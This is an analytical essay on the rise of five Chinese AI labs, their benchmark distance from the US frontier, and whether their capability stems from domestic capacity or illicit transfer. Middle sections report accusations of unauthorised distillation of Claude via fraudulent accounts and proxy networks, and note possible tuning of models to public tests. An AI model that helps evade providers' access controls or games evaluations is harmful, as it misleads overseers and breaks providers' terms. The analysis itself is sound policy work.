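# What the simultaneous rise of many Chinese AI labs shows about the sources of their capability

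## The five labs, their models and their distance from the frontier

Between December 2024 and November 2026, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax released large language models that scored close to the best American ones. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue any text it is given, which lets it answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks by itself. The frontier is the level of the best publicly available models at a given date. Since 2023, those models have come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

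People disagree about what the near-simultaneous rise of several Chinese firms to just behind the frontier shows about the sources of their ability. Some take it as a sign that China has the people, money and know-how to build such models unaided, since theft should help only a firm or two. Others reply that the firms all draw on the same published designs, pool of staff and outputs of American models. To weigh these arguments, it helps to know how close together in time the five labs rose and how near they came to the frontier.

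### The companies

DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also funds it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief that profiles four of the five companies, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report guesses at DeepSeek's value ranging from about $1 billion to $150 billion. They write that it succeeded with little or no direct state support. DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters ("weights") of its main models under a licence that allows almost any use.

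Alibaba is far larger, with a market value of around $380 billion in late 2025. Its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud, China's leading cloud provider, has built the Qwen models since April 2023. Alibaba publishes weights for Qwen models of many sizes, including some small enough to fit on a phone, but it has sold access to some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up also founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models and publishes their weights, with extra conditions for very large commercial users. Alibaba and Tencent are among its investors. Moonshot was worth about $4 billion in late 2025. By July 2026, it was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

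Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, and the company has released its GLM models since March 2021. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the fullest figures for the company. Z.ai earned $105 million in revenue in 2025 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so. Its market value rose from $7 billion at listing to $65 billion by July. Its backers include state entities and, again, Alibaba and Tencent, so Alibaba holds stakes in two of its rivals.

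MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021 and now also publicly listed, has the least public documentation of the five. It also publishes its weights, but the licence for its M3 model requires a separate agreement for businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*).

This section covers only five of China's AI labs. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, including Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan.

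### How a model is made, and what open weights are

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the developer feeds the network text split into short pieces called tokens and has it predict each next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the text.

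Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses only 32 billion parameters per token. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training would have taken roughly thirty times as many operations if all the parameters had been active.

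A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants. *Post-training* fixes this in two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning produced the "reasoning" models of late 2024 and after, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Kimi K2's fine-tuning included large numbers of synthetic examples of tool use, and its reinforcement learning included practice in real and simulated environments.

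The stages differ greatly in cost. Taboga cites DeepSeek's own figures for its reasoning model R1, which put computing for the base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and the reinforcement learning at about $294,000. Outside analysts have doubted DeepSeek's claims of low spending, but the proportion matters because post-training, the cheaper stage, is also the one where another company's model can most easily supply the examples.

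A developer who publishes weights puts the model's parameters online for anyone to download, run and modify. Open source in the full sense would also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the formal definition requires. Outsiders can therefore study a Chinese lab's design in detail and test the model on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they cannot look up what text it was trained on.

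### The releases, in order

The table lists the main releases. Most of the dates come from Meinhardt and colleagues, Lambert's timeline and the model tables of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch's capabilities index, explained below. A dash marks a model with no score in Epoch's tables.

| Date | Model | Lab | Index score |
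|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | – |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139 |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 139 |
| Jun 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | – |
| 11 Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | – |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3, July reasoning version | Alibaba | 146 |
| 28 Jul 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | – |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 146 |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146 |
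| 22 Dec 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 145 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148 |
| 11 Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 147 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 152 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Alibaba | 150 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | – |
| 16 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – |
| By Jul 2026 | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | – |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 158 |
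| Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | – |
| 4 Nov 2026 (weights) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – |
| Nov 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | – |

Alibaba launched the last of these without releasing its weights and claimed that it performs as well as models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

The labs' release dates and scores show how closely together they rose. In July 2025 three labs released flagship models within 17 days. By the end of that year four labs had models within two index points of one another, released over five months. In April 2026 three labs released models scoring 150 to 152 within two weeks, two of them on the same day. These scores have margins of error of several points either way, so the order within each cluster means little, but the clustering is clear. CAISI had already noted in its November 2025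 test of Kimi K2 Thinking that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier.

However, DeepSeek was nearly alone for the first few months, and the evidence that MiniMax fits the pattern is weaker than for the other four. Epoch's tables have no score for MiniMax, and none of its models is among the 25 top open models that Meinhardt and colleagues list for December 2025. Any argument that depends on the labs being equal should therefore leave MiniMax out.

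### Two ways of measuring distance

Individual tests go stale as models approach full marks, so Epoch AI combines many of them (39 at the end of 2025) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an unknown capability *C*. Each test has an unknown difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *s*, which tells how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. The expected score is

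1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the observed scores together. Models need not have taken the same tests, and success on a hard test counts as evidence of higher capability. The units are arbitrary: Epoch fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

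On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3's score was 158 and Claude Fable 5's, from Anthropic, was 163, a five-point gap, according to Mozilla. Epoch says eight points is equivalent to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart.

A model's distance from the frontier can also be measured in time, as the lag between the day the frontier first reached the model's score and the day the model's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag using a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until the next one, so by 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, though it was still the best open-weight model. The essay *How far behind are open models?* gives the same lag for R1, putting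 it 4.3 months, or 130 days, behind OpenAI's o1-preview.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 is behind the frontier depend heavily on the index used. Using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which leans towards coding and office-style tasks, scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind. Using a provisional ECI score, the same analyst got 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka's figure of 95 days, or about three months, falls in between.

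The distance is greater on hacking tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open-weight model on such tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

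Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with America. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. A year later Raschka still put the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the leading Chinese one. Such comparisons leave out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max.

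### A gap that opens and closes

Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag from 2023 to late 2025 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. Given that variation, the figures of 130, 95 and 64 days are not enough to conclude that the Chinese labs are steadily closing in.

The scores in the table show one of the swings. Alibaba's July 2025 model scored 146, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed 100 days earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 scored about the same in November and December, seven to eight months after o3's release. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the frontier to 153. So in the second half of 2025, more Chinese labs reached a similar level, but they all fell further behind the frontier. By the following April, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, though on the same measure GLM-5.1 was still eight months behind GPT-5. CAISI, using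 a different set of tests, also found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, until Kimi K3 came out, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The gap in cyber skills also narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of early and mid-2026 lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. But open models' average lag on Epoch AI's general index had grown slightly, from three months and seven points in October 2025 to four months and eight points in May 2026.

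*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle behind the swings. A frontier lab finds something new, such as reasoning, and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The paper divides the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that open models caught up in half the time in each era as in the one before. That trend is suggestive at best, because it rests on only two halvings and on benchmarks chosen partly by taste. The cycle is consistent with the other figures.

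A lab's lag in months can also shrink while its gap in index points stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. An eight-point gap now equals about four months, but at the earlier pace it would have equaled seven or eight. Part of the apparent catching up since 2023 is therefore due to faster progress at the frontier.

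Measuring the gap backwards also doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach today's leader. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the ECI trends and expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, in late December, more than eight months later. Moonshot moved faster than that on Raschka's index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, a model about as strong as Mythos Preview, within five months of Fable 5's June launch.

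### Why close scores can mislead

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show most clearly that public benchmarks can understate a model's distance from the frontier. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, against 93% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On a public set of competition mathematics, it scored 98.6%, against 99.5% and 100% respectively. The gap was much larger on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Mythos Preview 80.1% and GPT-5.5 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

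This could be because the public tests are now too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones, which all score just under 100%, or because developers have tuned their models to tests they can see. PortBench is both harder and hidden, so comparing its results with those of the public tests cannot separate the two explanations. The Chinese labs still cluster on this unseen test, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, within the margin of error of GLM-5.2's score.

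Developers also choose which results to publish. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 concerned images or tool-using tasks, and none concerned long documents, hacking or research-level mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first among all models at building web pages but scored about 39% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models score close to 90%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Taboga reports that K3 was also wordy, using about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, where the median model used 63 million, and that it ran at less than half the speed of its two main rivals.

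Unreleased models add to the distance. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* says its figure probably understates the gap whenever closed labs are holding back better models. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026, but the public didn't get a model of that class until June.

Some errors instead make the lag look longer than it is. The essay on open models' lag points out that testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so some closed model is likely to cross any given threshold early by luck, which lengthens the measured lag. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underrated them. These corrections look small beside a gap of 42% to 80%. The leading Chinese labs were probably about three to eight months behind the frontier for most of 2025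 and 2026, closer in a few visible skills such as web design, and further behind in the hardest mathematics and in hacking.

### The difference in computing power

The Chinese labs' lag of only a few months needs explaining because they have far fewer resources than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. American export controls have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese-made chips have not made up the difference.

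Individual training runs show a similar ratio. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivalled, took ten times as many. In Epoch's tables, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the July 2025 Qwen3 all fall between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴. The four companies used nearly the same amount of computation to reach nearly the same score, roughly a fifteenth of what Epoch guesses for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 may have used a hundred times as much as any of the four, but it scored only one to three points higher.

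Final training runs are also the smaller part of the expense. AI labs use most of their computing for experiments, and Epoch found that this was true of MiniMax and Zhipu too. A poorer lab can therefore try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for a time because demand exceeded its capacity. Alibaba is better placed than the start-ups because it has a large cloud business.

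It is unclear whether the computing gap is growing. In April 2026 Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that the gap had stayed roughly constant, which would explain the roughly constant lag, but it expected American data-centre construction to widen the gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the overall gap between Chinese and American AI may already be "actually widening".

Epoch considers three ways in which a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing could keep up: invent better methods faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. It doubts that the first favours the lab with less computing at all. Copying helps, but it takes months, and the labs with more computing can copy back. Epoch finds training on rivals' outputs the most compelling of the three. This could perhaps reduce the computing needed several-fold, though Epoch calls the evidence patchy.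 It does not expect all three combined to make up for a tenfold shortage.

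## The argument from many labs, premise by premise

Epoch AI's three explanations start from how little computing the Chinese labs have. Another line of reasoning starts from how many labs there are. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Several Chinese firms reached near-frontier level, within months of the best models, at about the same time.
2. Illicit transfer would help only one firm or a few.
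3. The firms succeeded independently of one another.
4. So the best explanation is broad domestic capacity: enough people, money, computing power and know-how inside China to do without illicit transfer.

Illicit transfer here covers stolen model weights, stolen trade secrets and unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which is the last of Epoch's three explanations. It is unauthorised when it breaks the other model's terms of use or access limits.

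The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion can be false even if every premise is true. Someone with strong separate evidence of theft could accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. The release dates and scores support the claim that four of the labs arrived at nearly the same time, and support it less firmly for MiniMax. Most of the dispute is about whether illicit transfer would stay within a few firms and whether the firms' successes were independent.

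### Who has argued this and who has denied it

Most writers use only part of the argument. *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (World Economic Forum, 2025), by the host of the China-focused Sinica Podcast, comes close to using all of it. The essay discusses DeepSeek, Qwen3 and MiniMax M1 together and attributes them to a 2017 state plan that made AI a national priority, a large supply of technical graduates, public investment funds, and university labs like the one that produced Zhipu. It concludes that these conditions made rapid progress "all but inevitable". But it never tests this explanation against the main rival, distillation. It also undercuts the independence premise, because a national programme that helped every firm is a shared cause.

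In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called the distillation campaigns serious but said that they "do not fully explain" the labs' progress. Distillation improves a model only so far, and American researchers recognise real innovations in the labs' published papers. Chan attributed the progress to a mixture of efficient model design, chip smuggling, rented computing abroad, distillation "and other factors". In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, also credits the labs with developing "key architectural and training advances that are now industry standards".

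Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, comes closest to the premise that illicit transfer helps only a few labs. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he objects to the growing claim that China as a whole distils, when Anthropic had named three of its many labs.

Anthropic has denied the inference most plainly. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that the labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models" and had been "incorrectly taken" as evidence that innovation could get around export controls. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, similarly concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

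Both statements are compatible with the labs being capable. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes the labs' staying close to their "world-class" talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls, and distillation. So Anthropic accepts that domestic capacity exists but disputes that it alone would have kept the labs close.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, includes the labs' supposed dependence on distillation in a list of unfounded assumptions. On this point, he mostly questions Anthropic's standing to complain, given its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, and doesn't estimate how much distillation helped. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, but the labs have an equally obvious interest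 in denying the charge.

### Ideas, data and the ability to use them

People who disagree about the "source" of a lab's capability often mean different things by the word. An outside source may give a lab an idea, training data, or the ability to carry out the work.

Ideas spread most easily. Once OpenAI had released o1, the first reasoning model, every other lab knew, without having to steal anything, that training a model to reason at length was possible and worth the money. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. In an earlier case that also required no theft, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

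China's own supply looks thinnest in data. American labs buy worked solutions and expert judgements from specialist companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Xu found no full-fledged industry of this kind in China, and researchers at one lab said they had tried local vendors and found the quality poor. Xu therefore sees distillation as a quick fix for missing data, most tempting to independent start-ups, since labs inside large companies can draw on data from the parent's other businesses. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes the gap look less fundamental. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that American labs distil from human experts, while Chinese labs distil from American models because models are far cheaper. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work if the labs needed them.

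The ability to carry out the work is the hardest of the three to take from someone else. It includes the computing clusters, the software that runs reinforcement learning, the practice tasks, and the judgement to choose experiments. Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make the student model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem in itself. Another model's answers also can't replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Beren adds that the usual bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are the variety of the practice tasks and errors in the automatic scoring, which each lab has to solve for itself. DeepSeek's R1 paper had already shown that reinforcement learning alone could turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model, though less efficiently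 than when training starts with examples of reasoning.

However, labs can also get outside help with reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a stronger model can grade the student model's attempts. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way. A weak model can grade simple arithmetic, but judging whether a model has correctly translated an entire program into another language takes a very capable one. American models could therefore matter more at this stage as the tasks get harder.

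This difference between kinds of source was central to a dispute in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Fable 5 had first launched in June, but even that longer window is too short for it to have shaped K3's design or pretraining, though long enough to collect examples for the last stages of fine-tuning. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Xian's reply also doesn't cover older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used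 for much longer.

### The routes into a lab

Each of these things can reach a lab by several routes, and the routes differ in how many labs one instance can help. The routes in the last three rows of the table make up illicit transfer.

| Route | What it mainly carries | Standing | How far one instance can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Ideas | Open to everyone | Every lab at once |
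| Open weights | A design, a working model, a teacher for making data | Licensed | Every lab at once |
| Hiring | Ability, unpublished ideas | Lawful, unless the recruit brings secrets | The hiring lab, then others as staff move on |
| Unauthorised distillation | Training data, grading | Breaks the provider's terms; whether it is theft is in dispute | Any lab that can get accounts |
| Stolen trade secrets | Ideas, code, data recipes | Illegal | One lab, unless someone passes them on |
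| Stolen weights | A finished model | Illegal | One lab, unless someone passes them on |

Distillation can be legitimate or illegitimate, depending on how it is done. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation, which makes smaller and more efficient models, but condemned large-scale covert distillation. Beren says that Chinese labs train on the outputs of one another's open models. The models' licences usually allow this.

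Some alleged sources don't fit the table. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* recounts off-the-record conversations in Beijing about resold data. A frontier lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples, with one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs could then allegedly buy part of the set for $1–2 million. This would be an ordinary purchase, but the resulting ability would still depend a good deal on American spending. The author did not verify the claims.

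The number of successful labs is much weaker evidence about where their chips came from than about where their know-how came from. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres. If so, both companies relied partly on computing power outside China, even if they took no ideas or data from anyone.

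### Would illicit transfer help only a few firms?

The premise is most plausible when the route is stolen weights. A firm that obtained a rival's finished model would have good commercial reasons to keep it from its own competitors, although a state agency behind the theft might share it more widely.

The premise looks wrong for unauthorised distillation. A lab needs only accounts and money. Anthropic says that commercial proxy services sell access to Claude to anyone who pays, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time. CNAS adds that the gains can spread without any new breach, because once one developer has built them into its model, others can distil from that model.

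The list of accused companies has also grown. Xu reasoned in mid-2026 that Anthropic had apparently not caught the labs inside big technology companies, since it would otherwise have named them. Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, now lists four firms: Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Distillation seems to extend well beyond the famous labs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American models.

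These are still accusations, and SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. But the premise is about what would happen if firms used illicit routes, and cheap access through proxies is enough to make it unreliable. Without that premise, the number of labs doesn't rule out distillation as the explanation for their success, though this doesn't show that distillation is the explanation.

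### Independent successes and common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of when coincidences call for a shared explanation, in a book published in 1956, after his death. If all the actors in a play fall ill on the same evening, we suspect something they all ate. More exactly, suppose two events A and B happen together more often than chance would allow:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

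If neither event causes the other, Reichenbach's *common cause principle* tells us to look for an earlier event C that makes each of them more likely and accounts for the connection. Once we know that C happened, learning about A tells us nothing further about B:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

and the same holds once we know that C did not happen. Here A and B might be Moonshot and Z.ai reaching near-frontier level. They are independent evidence about China's capacity only to the extent that nothing else links them.

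Many things could link the labs. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese labs first built their models on Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model family. Chan points out that Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method that cuts the computation needed for long texts. AI Proem's contacts said that most labs wait for DeepSeek's next open release and then concentrate on post-training. Everyone learned at once that reasoning models work, and historians of science know of many cases in which several groups made the same discovery at about the same time. The outputs of American models are another possible link.

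The speed of the followers also suggests links of some kind. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's remark that some Chinese labs started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to roughly match the best open models. It is hard to see how firms could do that if each had to discover everything alone. Their pace is consistent with a deep pool of engineers working from open designs, but also with firms sharing illicit data.

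Reichenbach's principle is a reason to look for a common cause, but it doesn't specify what kind. If the cause is DeepSeek's published designs, that doesn't imply anything illicit, and China still has at least one very inventive lab and several others that are good at building on its work. This is domestic capacity, but it is more concentrated than if five labs had made separate inventions.

The principle also has a well-known exception. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain both rose over the centuries, so they correlate, though nothing connects them. AI models have been improving almost everywhere, so some bunching of release dates and scores would appear even among unconnected labs.

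### A worked example

A likelihood ratio makes it possible to see how much these links matter. It compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | domestic capacity) ÷ P(evidence | theft)

We multiply the odds we gave before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get the odds we should hold afterwards. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds. All the probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. "Theft" stands for any illicit transfer.

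Suppose each of five labs succeeds with probability 0.6 if China has broad domestic capacity, and with probability 0.2 if each lab depends on its own theft. The probability that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, under domestic capacity and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, under separate thefts, so this outcome is 243 times as likely under domestic capacity. Someone who began with even odds would end up more than 99% sure of domestic capacity.

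Suppose instead that a single leak reaches all five labs with probability 0.2, and that all five succeed if it does and fail if it doesn't. The probability of five successes under theft is then 0.2, and the ratio falls to 0.078 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.39. The same five successes now slightly favour theft, and someone who began with even odds would give domestic capacity a 28% probability.

Even a small chance of a shared leak removes most of the argument's force. Suppose that, if there was theft, there is a 90% chance that the labs stole separately and a 10% chance that they depended on one leak. The probability of five successes given theft is then 0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.020, and the ratio falls from 243 to 3.8.

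Domestic capacity can have a common cause too. If all five labs depend on DeepSeek's designs and so succeed or fail together, the probability of five successes under domestic capacity is 0.6 instead of 0.078. The ratio against the single leak is then 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3 to 1. This is the same as for one successful lab, so the other four add no evidence.

| What happened | Assumption about theft | Assumption about capacity | Ratio |
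|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 labs succeed | Separate thefts | Independent | 243 |
| 5 of 5 succeed | One leak reaches all | Independent | 0.39 |
| 5 of 5 succeed | 10% chance of one leak | Independent | 3.8 |
| 5 of 5 succeed | One leak reaches all | All stand or fall together | 3 |
| 5 of 10 succeed | Separate thefts | Independent | 7.6 |

The last row corrects a different mistake, counting only the labs that succeeded. If ten labs tried and five succeeded, the five failures are evidence too. A failure has probability 0.4 under domestic capacity and 0.8 under separate thefts, so each one halves the ratio. Five failures reduce it from 243 to 243 ÷ 32, or about 7.6.

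The number of labs that tried therefore matters, and it is certainly more than five. Meinhardt and colleagues name six start-ups that people in China call the AI "tigers": Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Only the first three are in this comparison. Whether the other three count as failures depends on the standard used, but some labs have clearly fallen behind.

The failures are also hard to explain under the shared-leak theory. If a leak had reached all ten labs and guaranteed success, five of them would not have fallen behind. The theory's defenders would have to say either that the leak reached only some labs or that the others lacked the skill to use it, and the second explanation implies that ability mattered.

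### How many months later?

So far the example has treated domestic capacity and theft as rival explanations, but a capable lab can also distil. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lab with both advantages succeeds with probability 0.8. Five successes then have a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.078 for domestic capacity alone, so they favour the mixture by about 4 to 1. Because the mixture includes domestic capacity, the question of which of the two "really" explains the labs' rise has no good answer in that case.

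Assigning each source a percentage of the credit doesn't help either. Fine-tuning data is of little use to a lab that can't run reinforcement learning, and a lab that can run it still gets going faster with good starting data. If a lab would have failed without the data, and would also have failed without reinforcement learning, each is responsible for 100% of its success, and the percentages can't show which mattered more.

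It is more useful to ask how much later these labs would have arrived without a given source. The acceleration from a source is

(date the lab would have reached a level without it) − (date the lab did reach that level)

Losing a source can have a small effect even if a lab used it heavily, because the lab may have had a substitute. For the same reason, the effects of losing different sources don't add up. If American outputs and purchased expert data can replace each other, losing either might delay a lab by one month and losing both might delay it by eight.

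Savings in computing can be converted into months in the same way. Suppose a source lets a lab reach a given level with a third of the computing it would otherwise need. If the lab's effective computing (its chips multiplied by improvements in method) grows tenfold a year, the source saves about six months. If effective computing grows fourfold a year, the source saves nine or ten months. These growth rates are also illustrative, but they show that a source saves more time for a lab whose resources grow slowly, as they may under export controls.

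Most published views on distillation are rough answers to the counterfactual question. Xu expects that cutting it off would be "a temporary setback for some labs", mainly the independent ones. Beren doesn't think this would hamper the labs massively. Lambert says distillation can help a lab catch up much faster on a particular skill, but doubts that it is a crucial factor overall or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. CNAS argues that these are capable firms in a ruthless market, and that putting so much effort into something that didn't help them would be "a remarkable strategic error". Their effort is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs, but it costs little compared with buying chips, so a gain of a few weeks might justify it.

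Anthropic gives the only figure in months. It thinks that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with "at least several months" in May 2026. The estimate combines both measures and assumes that America's advantage in computing keeps growing, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of stopping distillation.

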